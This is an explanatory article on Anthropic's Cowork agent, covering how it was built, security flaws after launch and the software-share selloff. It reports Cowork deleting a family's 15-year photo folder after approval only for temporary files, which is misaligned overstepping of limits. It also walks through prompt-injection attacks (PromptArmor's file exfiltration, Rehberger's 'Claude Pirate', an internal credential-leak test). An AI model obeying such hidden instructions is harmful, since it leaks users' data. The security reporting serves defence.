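A few hand-edited lines would explain the difference between "pretty much all" and "all". Some retellings were further from the original claim. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Built Claude CoWork in 10 Days. Is Your Job Next?* claimed that Cowork contained "zero human code" and that this detail was "buried in the announcement", but it does not appear there. Axios claimed in its headline that the tool wrote itself, and Latent Space repeated the idea in March in its introduction to an interview with Rieseberg. Cowork can't have written its own first version,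 though it soon helped fix bugs.

### Three to eight Claude sessions for each developer

Rieseberg also wrote on X that the team met in person to decide what the product should do and how the main parts of the program would fit together. He said each developer then managed three to eight Claude sessions, which built features, fixed bugs or researched possible solutions.

A developer running four sessions at once might have one building the sidebar that shows Claude's progress, another finding out why the VM fails to start on some Macs, and two trying different ways to preview a spreadsheet. When a session stops, the developer looks at the result, corrects it or assigns the next task, and turns to another session. Because the developer can look at only one session at a time, someone with eight sessions has less time to check each one than someone with three.

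Rieseberg told Axios that the team described what it needed, let Claude handle the implementation and steered along the way. He said they spent more time on product and architecture decisions than on "writing individual lines of code", so they may have written some code themselves.

He gave Latent Space a more detailed example. Within the first week of working on Cowork, he noticed that he was using it for programming, which was not its purpose. He had been going through Anthropic's internal list of crash reports, picking out the bugs that looked fixable and telling Claude to fix them one at a time. He then handed over the picking as well:

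1. Cowork opens the crash reports and reads the whole list.
2. It separates the bugs that Anthropic can fix from those that lie in the operating system.
3. For each fixable bug, it writes a text file with instructions for another Claude.
4. It starts a separate Claude Code session on Anthropic's servers for each file.

Rieseberg can then go to his next meeting while the sessions work on the bugs.

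Because code now took less effort to write, the team also changed how it chose between ideas. In the older method Rieseberg described, a product manager asks customers about their problems and drafts a specification, and a team then designs and builds the product. He said people at Anthropic now often skip even writing a memo, build all the candidates and keep the best. He wants to settle technical choices the same way, by trying each version on a small group of users.

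People still had to debate some decisions. Rieseberg thought the most important was whether Cowork should run on the user's computer or in the cloud. He favoured the user's computer, partly because many websites lock an account when they see the same login from two places. Claude could write code for either design, but someone had to judge which one users would accept.

### What the week and a half left out

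Rieseberg gave the fullest account of the schedule in an April interview on the MAD Podcast, which appears in The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic Just Changed Software Again*. During the December holidays he had seen newsletters and tutorials showing non-technical people where to find the terminal so they could use Claude Code, and he took this as a sign of strong demand. Cherny then told him he should ship something, probably by Friday, and Rieseberg negotiated an extension over the weekend to Monday. He said the team met ten days before the release to work out what the product should be. That would be Friday 2 January, counting back from the release on Monday 12 January.

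But the team built on earlier prototypes. Rieseberg told Latent Space, as an "important qualifier" to the ten-day figure, that people at Anthropic had been making prototypes for "easily a year and a half", all aimed at moving users from asking Claude questions to giving it tasks. The Cowork team picked the best pieces out of them. One colleague had built a version of Claude Code inside the desktop app for people who didn't want to write code, and it looked much like Cowork. While connecting it to Anthropic's data warehouse, that project's team found that Claude needed only a text file explaining where the data was and how to ask for it. The discovery led to skills, which Cowork used from the start.

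The parts Anthropic had already built mattered even more. Rieseberg said the team never considered rebuilding Claude Code, because it started from the idea that Cowork should be Claude Code with things added on top. Anthropic also had the desktop app, the connectors and the browser extension. He compared this to making a website with React, a free library of ready-made parts that many web developers use. People don't count the years spent developing React when they say how long the website took.

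On the MAD Podcast he described Cowork as a combination of Claude Code, a VM and some interface. The Decoder had guessed in January that the week and a half covered mainly the front end, the part users see. That is probably too narrow, because connecting a VM to the app and to the user's folder takes substantial back-end work. It is unclear how much of that work the team took from a prototype.

When the podcast's host asked whether Claude Code had built all of Cowork, Rieseberg answered only the part about time. He said that nothing in software truly starts from scratch, and that it would be "inaccurate" to say he had started the project without any preparation.

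Cowork's reuse of existing parts also weakens the idea, which investors took up within weeks, that a small team with an AI could copy a business program in days. One of the Latent Space hosts argued, and Rieseberg agreed, that an existing platform becomes more valuable when code is easier to produce, because its owner can quickly combine the parts into new products. A newcomer with ten days and Claude Code could have built an interface, but would have had to get the underlying agent elsewhere.

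### Anthropic's figures for AI-written code

Anthropic was making claims about its code as a whole before Cowork. In March 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within 12, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. About six months later he said that the 90 per cent prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When his interviewer asked whether he meant all the company's code, he replied that it held on many teams but "not uniformly". In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research concluded that only a minority of teams had reached 90 per cent. It estimated that, across the company, AI wrote closer to 50 per cent of the lines merged into the shared code.

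Cherny's own figures were higher. Willison (2025) quotes a December post in which Cherny said that he had completed 259 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in 30 days and that Claude Code had written every line. His changes added about 40,000 lines and removed about 38,000, so the code grew by only about 2,000.

On 29 January, Nolan (2026) reported Cherny as saying that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the code across the rest of the company. In an interview that The Pragmatic Engineer (2026) published on 4 March, he put the average at about 80 per cent. The figures conflict unless he was speaking loosely in January or gave the interview well before it was published. The 80 per cent figure looks more careful, because he presented it as an average and gave 100 per cent only for his own work. By that figure, Amodei's second prediction, that AI would write essentially all code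 within a year, had nearly come true at his own company.

By June, Cherny was saying that Claude Code wrote all of Anthropic's code and that the amount of code had risen eightfold since the start of the year, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic warned in a blog post, "When AI Builds Itself", that eightfold was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because counting lines rewards volume over quality (Fortune, 2026).

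Even an exact share of the lines Claude wrote would be a poor measure of its share of the work. If a developer spends a morning deciding how Cowork should ask before deleting a file, and Claude then writes the 300 lines that do it, Claude has done 100 per cent of the coding but only part of the work. Cherny told Platformer that typing code used to take perhaps half of his day, and that he spent the rest talking to users, planning, debugging and thinking through how something worked.

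### How much faster, and how good

There is no direct measure of how much Claude Code sped up the work on Cowork, because no second team built the same product by hand for comparison. Anthropic has not published a count of the defects that users found afterwards or the history of the code, which would show what the team added during those ten days and what it already had.

Cowork was also well suited to being written by Claude Code. Cherny told Platformer that people often quote him out of context as saying that coding is "solved". He said he meant the kind of coding he does himself, on fairly new and simple programs such as Anthropic's desktop app, which includes Cowork. He said the model still makes mistakes on the large, complicated programs of customers such as NASA. The Algorithmic Bridge similarly called Cowork a "home game", because Anthropic's engineers know both the tool and the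 code they use it on.

At a talk for the start-up programme Y Combinator, Cherny asked a couple of hundred people whether Claude Code wrote all of their code, and about half raised their hands. The audience came mostly from companies of a few people, whose programs can't have been very old, so the response fits his own description of where the method works.

Cowork may have reached users so quickly largely because Anthropic limited the first release. It released an unfinished product, for Macs only, to subscribers on its most expensive individual plan, and kept it in a separate tab where mistakes wouldn't disrupt Chat. A company that had to support every customer from the first day would have needed far longer, however fast it wrote the code.

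In June, Cherny said the bottleneck at Anthropic had moved from writing code to reviewing it, according to Fortune's *Claude Code is writing all the code* (2026). Several Claude agents review code together, each with a different perspective, and he said this catches "pretty much every bug". He gave no number, and because Claude also writes the code, the reviewers may share the author's blind spots. He was describing the company's practice in June, and the Cowork team may have worked differently in January. Lenny's Newsletter's *How the engineer behind Claude Cowork actually uses Claude* adds that Rieseberg never reads the code Claude writes and judges it by its output, but the episode is about his personal projects, such as a 3D model of a house.

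On launch day VentureBeat quoted Simon Smith, an executive at Klick Health, who asked on X whether everyone could now agree that Claude Code's work on Cowork was "at least somewhat of a recursive improvement loop". Recursive self-improvement, as Fortune summarises Anthropic's blog post, would mean an AI system that designs, builds and improves its own successors without people. Cowork falls well short of that. Claude Code wrote a new program around an existing model, Claude Opus 4.5, without changing the model, and people noticed the demand, set the deadline and decided what to build. But AI did take over a large share of the programming at an AI company, which may help the company build its next model sooner.

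### Did the speed make Cowork less safe?

Two days after the launch, Willison (2026) wrote about an attack that could get a user's files out of Cowork. The flaw was older than Cowork, so neither the ten-day schedule nor the AI that wrote the code could have caused it.

The schedule may still have mattered. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that the risks of prompt injection and file deletion "aren't new with Cowork". It was therefore exposing a new group of users to known risks, and many of them would be less able than programmers to spot an attack. A few more weeks might have been enough to close this gap before people connected folders of their own documents.

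Haste is more likely to have caused the faults in the new parts, such as the freezes at start-up and the missing confirmation before deletions. Anthropic added the confirmation so soon after the launch that a delay of a few days would probably have been enough to include it.

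## Stolen and deleted files: the first problems with write access

On launch day, Anthropic warned users that Claude could delete their files if told to and might misread instructions. Anthropic therefore advised giving "very clear guidance" about anything destructive. It also warned of prompt injection, in which hidden text can make Claude act against its user's wishes. Anthropic said it had built defences against this, but that making agents safe was still "an active area of development in the industry".

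Within four weeks of Cowork's launch, a security company showed how an outsider could steal a user's files, and an investor reported that Cowork had deleted 15 years of his family's photos.

### The advice to users

On launch day, Willison quoted several precautions from Anthropic's help page. Anthropic advised users to keep sensitive files, such as financial documents, out of Claude's reach and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". They were also to limit the browser extension to trusted sites, and to allow Claude's code to contact extra internet addresses only if they trusted them. ITPro reported that Anthropic also urged people to keep separate backups and consider limiting Cowork to a single folder. By 10 February, Anthropic was reminding users on the help page that they remained responsible for anything Claude did on their behalf, including sending messages,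 making purchases and changing data.

Anyone who strictly followed the advice about financial documents would have given up much of what Anthropic was advertising. Anthropic's examples included expense screenshots and a folder of contracts. A commenter in the Hacker News thread on the announcement pointed out that the desktop Cowork tidied in the demonstration video had folders called Documents, Photos and Projects.

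Willison thought the last precaution was unfair because it asked "regular non-programmer users" to look out for signs of an attack. He credited Anthropic with honesty, since no company can promise that its filters will stop every future attack. Someone on Hacker News replied that only Max subscribers had access and that they probably knew a fair amount about computers, but Anthropic opened Cowork to Pro subscribers four days later. Another commenter compared the advice to telling people not to click on suspicious links, and expected it to work just as badly.

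Anthropic later accepted part of Willison's argument. In its May account of Cowork's design, it wrote that a non-technical worker "shouldn't be expected to judge" terminal commands, so the product should set a fixed boundary around the agent. But in November 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* still advised users to monitor Claude for suspicious actions, in the same words as at launch.

### PromptArmor's demonstration

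PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security monitoring, published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* on 14 January, two days after the launch. In its demonstration, a user connects a folder of confidential property files, including appraisals and loan estimates. The user also gives Cowork a document of the kind people find online and asks Claude to use it to analyze the files. The document contains hidden instructions. Claude follows them and sends a loan estimate to an outsider, who can read the financial figures and partial Social Security numbers in it.

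Cowork never asked for approval. Anthropic had said Claude would ask about "significant actions," and most people would count sending their loan papers to a stranger as one.

Anthropic's more detailed advice would not have helped this user much either. By 10 February, Anthropic was advising people on its help page not to try to check every command, but to look for unexpected patterns, such as Claude opening files they hadn't mentioned or doing more than they had asked. That is more realistic to ask of an office worker, but this user had asked Claude to read the property files, so there was nothing odd about Claude opening the loan estimate. The clearest sign of the theft was a command in a part of the window that the user had to click to expand, and they would have needed to understand code to see what was wrong with it.

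PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, which The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* describes as Anthropic's weakest model. Cowork launched on Claude Opus 4.5, which is better at resisting hidden instructions. PromptArmor got Opus 4.5 to leak data too, in a second scenario where a user building an AI tool uploads a malicious guide and Claude sends out customer records. That scenario involved a developer, though, and Cowork was meant for office workers. PromptArmor did not report how often the attacks worked on either model.

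The next day a member of a mailing list at Brookhaven National Laboratory, an American research centre, advised colleagues against using Cowork for now, except perhaps in careful experiments. In the message, part of the laboratory's *Introducing Cowork, a powerful new tool for your desktop* (2026), he added that, scary headlines aside, the attack did "require some contrivance". The victim does have to obtain the attacker's document and use it in the same session as confidential files, but people download guides and templates all the time. On launch day a Hacker News commenter had suggested that tax guidance, or documents posted on a homeowners' association's Facebook page, could carry such an attack, and noted that these files don't arouse the suspicion that a downloaded program does. The Decoder made a similar point, that people can learn to spot phishing emails but have no comparable defence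 against hidden instructions.

PromptArmor staged the theft itself, and the press reports on it name no real victims. PromptArmor also warned that connectors would make such attacks more serious. In *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, Apostol (2026) cites Gal Moyal of the security company Noma Security, who explained that an attacker in control of Claude can use whatever the user has connected to it, for example to send emails or publish posts under the user's name. Margaret Cunningham of Darktrace, another security company, told Apostol that people with technical knowledge can protect themselves by isolating an agent or avoiding risky connectors. Cowork's intended users usually don't know how to do either.

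### The same flaw, reported in October

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, found the weakness before Cowork existed. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack on the tool that runs code in Claude's ordinary chat. When a user asks Claude to summarise a document, instructions hidden in it make Claude send the user's most recent conversation to Rehberger. The attack worked on his first try, but Claude then refused his instructions for a long while, until he made them look less suspicious. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* and Apostol both say he found the weakness in Claude Code, but his own post clearly places it in chat.

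Rehberger reported the flaw to Anthropic on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a service that companies use to receive such reports. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope because it considered the flaw a model safety problem. Rehberger thought this was the wrong category. "Safety protects you from accidents," he wrote. "Security protects you from adversaries." On 30 October Anthropic told him that such flaws were in scope and that it had closed the report by mistake because of a problem with its process. Rehberger had already proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

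Eleven weeks after his report, Anthropic released Cowork with the same weakness. The consequences could be worse than in chat because Cowork gave Claude access to a whole folder of the user's documents. PromptArmor said it published because Anthropic had acknowledged the risk but left users to avoid it.

Anthropic had accepted by 30 October, ten weeks before the launch, that the report was valid, so the flaw is harder to excuse than one nobody had noticed. The mistaken closure of the report lasted only five days and doesn't explain why the flaw was still there at launch.

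### What Anthropic fixed, and when

Apostol reported on 16 January that Anthropic had first responded by stressing that users should monitor what Claude was doing. By then Anthropic had also said it would update Cowork's VM to change how the VM interacted with the service involved in the leak. On launch day, Rieseberg had written on Hacker News that there was "much more to do" on safety and that the documentation reflected how early the product was.

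On 25 May, Anthropic confirmed in its account of Cowork's design that it had fixed the flaw. The account described the same kind of leak and credited an outside report without naming PromptArmor. Five days later, Willison (2026) identified this leak as the flaw he had covered in January. The fix is a check inside the VM that lets the relevant requests out only if they belong to the user's own session. Rehberger had proposed a similar check in October.

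Anthropic gave no date for the fix, but it must have come between mid-January and 25 May. Users in February had no easy way to know whether the flaw had been fixed. The help page from 10 February warned that the chance of an attack was "still non-zero" but did not mention this flaw.

According to Anthropic, the data got out even though the VM worked as designed. Anthropic had treated the list of permitted addresses as a list of safe destinations and overlooked what someone could do once a request reached one of them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) draws the more general lesson that permitting an address gives access to every function available there. Anthropic also noted that a component it had written itself failed, while the widely used software underneath did not.

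The fix blocked one way of sending out stolen data, but it didn't stop Claude from following hidden instructions. Better models follow them less often. Anthropic reported in May that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model, succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went, the figure rose to between 5 and 6 per cent. Anthropic concludes that training and filters can never be fully effective and can't be the only defence.

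### The Davidov family's photos

The best-known loss of files involved no attacker. The account comes from Nick Davidov, a co-founder of the venture capital firm DVC, who described it in posts on X in February. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the deletion as an allegation and dates it to 7 February 2026 (*Incident 1441*).

Davidov asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. Cowork asked for permission to delete some temporary Microsoft Office files, which Office creates while a document is open and nobody needs afterwards, and he agreed. Cowork then told him that it had mistakenly deleted a folder with all the photos his wife had taken on her camera over the past 15 years, including pictures of their children, friends' weddings and travel.

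Davidov wrote that Cowork had been trying to rename the folder. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which Claude gave more detail, saying that its script had deleted what it "thought was a separate empty folder" but was in fact the existing photos folder. Both explanations can be true, since a script can rename a folder by making a new one, moving the contents across and deleting the old one. Claude's explanation of its own error could be wrong, but nobody has offered a better one.

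Davidov then looked for the photos in several places, as dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files* recounts from his posts:

- They weren't in the Trash, because Cowork had deleted them with a terminal command, which skips it.
- They weren't in iCloud Drive, Apple's online storage, because it had already copied the change from the Mac.
- His wife had never set up Time Machine. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that Time Machine "failed", which wrongly suggests that she had a backup.
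- Software for recovering deleted data from the disk found nothing.

Davidov phoned Apple, whose support staff pointed him to an iCloud feature he hadn't known about. Users can recover files deleted from iCloud Drive within the last 30 days, according to Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*. He wrote that he was watching "tens of thousands of files" load and had nearly had a heart attack.

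The family got the photos back because the desktop happened to be synced to iCloud and Claude reported the mistake straight away. If the folder had existed only on the Mac, or if nobody had missed it for two months, the photos would probably have been lost permanently. If Claude had simply reported a tidy desktop, the family might not have noticed the loss until much of the 30-day recovery period had passed.

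Davidov advised people to keep Cowork away from their real files and not to let it touch "anything that is hard to repair". He concluded that the technology was not ready for the mainstream. His case alone can't show whether he is right, because it doesn't show how often such losses happen. But the loss is hard to blame on inexperience, since Davidov had told Business Insider the previous autumn that his fund had replaced its analysts with AI agents.

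Well-documented losses from Cowork are otherwise scarce. In January, Brian Madden of Citrix complained of destroyed files. Landymore lists similar accounts about other companies' agents. A programmer said that one of Google's agents had wiped his hard drive when it was supposed to clear a cache, and a business owner said that an agent from the start-up Replit had deleted a key company database. These accounts also come from the people affected, but they suggest that the problem is common to agents that can delete data, not specific to Cowork. On launch day, a Hacker News commenter predicted many such stories from parents, students and non-technical colleagues.

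### Protection against attacks and mistakes

An attack and a mistake can begin with the same request, such as going through a folder of documents. In PromptArmor's demonstration, Claude followed an outsider's instructions, while in Davidov's case it made a mistake trying to do what he wanted. The owner of a stolen loan estimate still has the file but can't take back the thief's copy, whereas the Davidovs lost their photos and no one else got them. A precaution that works well in one case may therefore be useless in the other.

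| Precaution | Theft by an attacker | Mistaken deletion | Bad edit or overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting a narrow folder | Limits what the attacker can take | Limits what Claude can delete | Limits what Claude can spoil |
| Keeping a separate backup | No protection | Restores the files | Restores the old version, if the user notices in time |
| Deletion prompt | No protection | Works if the user can tell what Claude is about to delete | No protection |

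Limiting Claude to a narrow folder is the only one of these measures that helps against everything in the table. It works best for jobs such as tidying, where Claude doesn't need the valuable files. Davidov, for example, could have moved the photos off the desktop first. In PromptArmor's scenario, though, the user wanted Claude to analyse the confidential files, such as a loan estimate, so a smaller folder would only have reduced the number of documents at risk.

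Users can also share more than they realise, because access to a desktop includes every folder on it, even old or forgotten ones. Syracuse University warned in its security notes on Anthropic's agent that users "may not fully understand the scope of access they are granting".

A backup has to be outside the connected folder so that Claude can't change it. A synced copy is a poor substitute because whatever happens to the original also happens to the copy, as the Davidovs found with iCloud. Apple's 30-day recovery is for deleted files, so it may not help someone whose spreadsheet still exists but contains the wrong numbers.

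Attackers may want to alter files rather than steal them. In the Hacker News thread, Willison gave the example of a hidden instruction that makes Claude report sales in Germany as 10 per cent lower than they were. The attack would work even if Claude had no way to send data out. A backup would restore any file Claude had changed, but it couldn't correct a figure the user had already passed on to a manager.

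Some attacks get past both the filters and the user. In February 2026 Anthropic tested its own staff by having a researcher email an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work but included an instruction to send login details to an outside address, and the employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the test 25 times, Claude sent the details 24 times. Claude's defences are designed to catch text that conflicts with what the user wants, and here the instructions came from the user. Asking the employee for approval might not have helped much, because they already believed the task was legitimate. Anthropic concluded that only fixed limits on what Claude can read and where it can send data would have stopped the attack.

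### What the deletion prompt misses

Anthropic added the deletion prompt in Cowork's first week. The Decoder listed it among the updates since launch when it reported the opening to Pro subscribers, so Anthropic must have added it between 12 and 16 January. That was about three weeks before Davidov's loss, and the prompt seems to have been working then, since he described Cowork asking about the Office files. Anthropic's help page did not yet list the prompt among its safety measures on 10 February, but later versions do.

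The current prompt appears before Claude permanently deletes files, and Claude can't delete them until the user selects "Allow". The user has to decide whether the deletion is harmless, often based on little more than Claude's description.

Davidov approved the deletion of temporary Office files, but Cowork deleted a folder of photos. The published accounts don't establish whether Cowork asked him again before deleting the folder or whether his first approval covered both. A second prompt might not have saved the photos, because Claude had misidentified the folder as empty. The prompt would presumably have described it that way, and Davidov would have had no reason to refuse.

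Approval prompts in general have this weakness. Users can stop an action they don't want if Claude describes it correctly. When Claude is wrong about what it is deleting, the user approves the description and Claude deletes something else. A prompt would protect people better if the app took the details from the disk instead of from Claude. Davidov would surely have stopped if the prompt had shown that the folder contained thousands of photos.

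The prompt also doesn't apply to edits, so Claude can overwrite a file without asking. Renaming can also overwrite files. For example, if Claude's script gives the same name to two receipts from the same shop on the same day, the second may replace the first unless the script checks for duplicate names.

Anthropic could make Cowork ask before it edits a file, but editing files is much of what Cowork is for. A user who asked for changes to 30 documents might have to answer 30 questions, and would probably soon stop reading them, as many Claude Code users did.

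Anthropic describes the approval prompt more broadly in its marketing than in its safety advice. On its product page, Anthropic promises that "Deleting anything needs your approval." According to its safety page, the prompt covers permanent deletions by default but not computer use, a feature added after launch that lets Claude click and type on the user's screen. With computer use, Claude can delete files through any app the user has approved, even outside the connected folders. Dartmouth College's guide, *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, repeats that Claude always asks before permanently deleting files, but adds that "no protection eliminates all risk".

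By May, Anthropic also offered a firmer safeguard, a setting that lets Claude read and change the files in a folder but not delete them. It works even if Claude misunderstands what is in the folder or the user doesn't read a prompt carefully. It could have protected the Davidovs' photos, but it would still allow bad edits. A read-only setting prevents those too, but then Claude can't tidy the folder.

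## The fall in software shares, 12 January to 24 February 2026

After Cowork's launch, investors sold shares in companies it might compete with. They sold in two waves, which later accounts often treat as one. The first came in the week of the launch, when subscription software companies such as Intuit and Adobe lost more than a tenth of their value. The second came at the start of February, after Anthropic released a set of plugins for Cowork. It began with legal publishers and spread within two days to lenders, advertising groups and Indian outsourcing firms.

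### The week of the launch

Anthropic launched Cowork on a Monday. By the end of that week, shares in Intuit, which owns the tax program TurboTax, had fallen 16 per cent in their worst week since 2022. Shares in Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, and Salesforce, whose software helps companies keep track of their customers, each fell more than 11 per cent. The Decoder's *Software stocks see worst start to year since 2022* (2026), which cites these figures from the financial news agency Bloomberg, links the falls to enthusiastic posts about Cowork and Claude Code on X and LinkedIn.

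The same article reports a 15 per cent fall in a group of subscription-software shares that the bank Morgan Stanley tracks, and Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026) repeated the figure on 18 January. That figure covers the whole year to date, including six days of trading before Cowork came out. Investors were already selling software shares by then, and the group had lost 11 per cent during 2025, so only part of the 15 per cent fall was part of the first wave.

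The selling continued for the rest of January. S&P's index of North American software companies fell three weeks in a row and ended the month 15 per cent lower, its worst month since October 2008, according to Bloomberg's *‘Get Me Out’*. Some of this had little to do with Anthropic. On 29 January Microsoft lost $357 billion of market value after reporting slower growth in its cloud business. ServiceNow fell 10 per cent and SAP 15 per cent after reporting their results, according to Bloomberg (2026). Shares in video-game companies also fell after Google began releasing a tool that creates virtual worlds from text or images.

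### What the plugins contained

On Friday 30 January, Anthropic added plugins to Cowork. A plugin is a package that adapts Cowork to one kind of job. According to Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins*, it can contain skills, connectors, sub-agents and slash commands (typed shortcuts that start a task). A sales plugin, for example, could connect Claude to a company's customer database, teach it how the company sells, and add commands for researching a possible customer or following up a call. All the parts are files, so a company can edit them to suit how it works.

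Anthropic published 11 plugins that its staff had built and used. Ten covered productivity, company document search, sales, finance, data analysis, legal work, marketing, customer support, product management and biology research. The eleventh helped users make their own. All 11 were open source, and every paying Claude user could install them in Cowork. Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026), published the same day, treated the release as one more reason for investors to be excited about Anthropic.

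Anthropic designed the legal plugin for companies' in-house lawyers. It depends on a playbook, a text file in which the legal department writes down what it will accept in a contract. Anthropic's *Legal Productivity Plugin*, the guide that comes with it, includes a sample playbook and describes how a contract review works:

1. A lawyer types `/review-contract` and uploads a supplier's contract. Claude asks which side the company is on, when it needs to sign and what matters most.
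2. Claude compares each clause with the playbook. In the sample, the company wants to limit each side's liability to 12 months of fees and will accept a limit of between 6 and 24 months. If the contract sets no limit at all, the playbook calls for a senior or outside lawyer.
3. Claude marks each clause green, yellow or red, and suggests new wording for the yellow and red ones.
4. The lawyer shares the analysis with the colleagues who are negotiating the deal.

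Another command, `/triage-nda`, sorts confidentiality agreements by colour. Green ones can be sent for signature, yellow ones have specific points for a lawyer to check, and red ones need a full review. The plugin also helps with compliance, for example by checking agreements about personal data against European and Californian privacy law, or drafting replies to people who ask what data the company holds on them. Other commands look up existing agreements with a supplier and prepare a morning briefing.

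In *AI and the legal profession* (2026), the Australian law firm Allens told its clients that the plugin was a "starter kit" of ready-made workflows. That description seems fair, since the plugin's files are mainly written instructions for a model that people could already use, and they include no collection of court decisions. The sample playbook reflects American law, so a company elsewhere has to rewrite it. Anthropic says on its product page, *Legal*, that licensed attorneys should review everything the plugin produces.

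### Tuesday 3 February

The steepest falls came on Tuesday 3 February, although investors had had all of Monday to respond to the plugins. Easton, Ren and Reinicke report in *Anthropic AI tool sparks US$285 bil rout in software, financial services* that the falls started in Europe before the American market opened, as traders pointed to the release on Anthropic's website. RELX, the British owner of the legal database LexisNexis, lost 14 per cent. Its Dutch competitor Wolters Kluwer lost about 13 per cent, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026).

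Trading then opened in New York and Toronto. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news agency, closed 15.83 per cent lower, its largest one-day fall on record. LegalZoom, an American legal-technology company, fell 19.68 per cent, according to CNN.

The press has given Thomson Reuters' loss as both 16 and 18 per cent, mainly because reporters checked the price at different times of day. The shares were down nearly 11 per cent before the American market opened. *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* (Marchese, 2026) reported a fall of more than 17 per cent in Toronto shortly before noon. Reuters reported a fall of nearly 18 per cent and described the shares as "on track" for a record loss, which indicates that trading had not finished. But the same article gave closing prices for other companies, which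 made the 18 per cent look final, and ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* repeated it as the fall for the day. The shares closed down about 16 per cent, the figure Reuters used the next day.

Marchese thought the plugin threatened Thomson Reuters' tools for automating legal work more than its database. Those tools did some of the same things as the plugin and had become a large part of the company's growth plans. An in-house lawyer looking for a court decision would still need something like Westlaw.

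Investors also sold shares in companies with no obvious connection to contracts. The London Stock Exchange Group, which earns much of its money from financial data, fell 13 per cent, and its competitor FactSet fell 10.51 per cent. Osipovich and Dummett found this odd in *AI Threatens a Wall Street Cash Cow*, because the legal plugin seemed to have little to do with financial data. But Anthropic had released a finance plugin and a data plugin on the same day, so investors may have been reacting to all the plugins.

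The companies that had fallen in January fell again. Intuit lost nearly 11 per cent, and Salesforce and ServiceNow about 7 per cent each (Lee and Salve, 2026, *Global software stocks extend losses amid fears over AI-led disruption*). Intuit was down more than 34 per cent since the start of the year. Among advertising groups, Omnicom lost 11.2 per cent and Publicis more than 9 per cent, though Publicis had also published its results that day.

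Measures of the software industry as a whole fell by less. The iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector fund, which investors often use to follow the industry, lost 4.6 per cent. A group of American software shares that Goldman Sachs tracks lost 6 per cent, and the S&P 500 software and services index lost nearly 4 per cent. The falls differ because the measures contain different companies and weight them differently. Microsoft, for instance, lost only 2.9 per cent, so an index that weights companies by size would have fallen less than one that weights them equally. The S&P 500, which covers large American companies in all industries, fell 0.84 per cent.

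Shares in investment firms fell because the firms had lent money to software companies or bought them outright. If software companies lose customers, some may not be able to repay their loans. Shares in Blue Owl, a large lender to such companies, fell 9.76 per cent. The bank Barclays estimated that software made up about 20 per cent of the investments of business development companies, which are funds that lend to private businesses, up from around 10 per cent in 2016 (Wirz and Pitcher, *AI Disruption Fears Roil Software Industry, and the Stock Market*).

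### Where "SaaSpocalypse" came from

Jeffrey Favuzza, who works on the share-trading desk at the investment bank Jefferies, gave the fall its nickname. "We call it the 'SaaSpocalypse,'" he told Bloomberg, "an apocalypse for software-as-a-service stocks." He said people were selling everything regardless of price. Software as a service (SaaS) is software that customers use over the internet and pay for by subscription, often per user.

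Bloomberg published Favuzza's remark on 3 February, in an article that gives Thomson Reuters' share price before the American market opened. He was therefore describing the weeks of selling that came before most of that Tuesday's losses. His "we" suggests that his colleagues were already using the word. Others soon applied it more widely. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, uses it for the whole fall from 12 January to 23 February.

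### India and the rest of Asia

On Wednesday 4 February the selling reached India, whose large IT companies write, test and maintain software for clients abroad. Their business depends on assigning many employees to each project. An analyst at the Indian firm Systematix Group said that clients who used Claude for coding might need smaller teams from their suppliers, which would then have fewer hours to bill (quoted in Kumar M and Tandon 2026, *Anthropic’s AI plug-ins shake India’s staffing-intensive IT sector; stocks dive 6%*). His argument was about Claude Code, not the new plugins for office work.

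While the market was still open, Kumar M and Tandon reported that India's IT index was down 6.3 per cent and heading for its worst day since March 2020. Later that day, Lee and Salve put the fall at 5.8 per cent, with Infosys down 7.3 per cent and Tata Consultancy Services down 7 per cent. Part of the fall reversed a gain from the day before, when Indian IT shares rose on news of a trade deal with the United States.

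Elsewhere in Asia, the Japanese IT company TIS fell almost 16 per cent and the Chinese software company Kingdee more than 12 per cent. Xero, which sells accounting software by subscription, fell as much as 16 per cent in Sydney during the day.

In the United States, most of the companies with the largest losses recovered a little on Wednesday but stayed below where they had started the week (Zahn, 2026, *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*). Thomson Reuters gained nearly 2 per cent. The S&P 500 software and services index slipped 0.73 per cent, its sixth fall in a row.

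### Claude Opus 4.6 and the later announcements

On Thursday 5 February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a model it promoted for financial research, among other work. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* that FactSet shares lost another 10 per cent and that S&P Global, Moody's and the exchange operator Nasdaq also fell sharply. Nolan's article at one point dates the reaction to Friday, but Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026) had already described it on Thursday evening.

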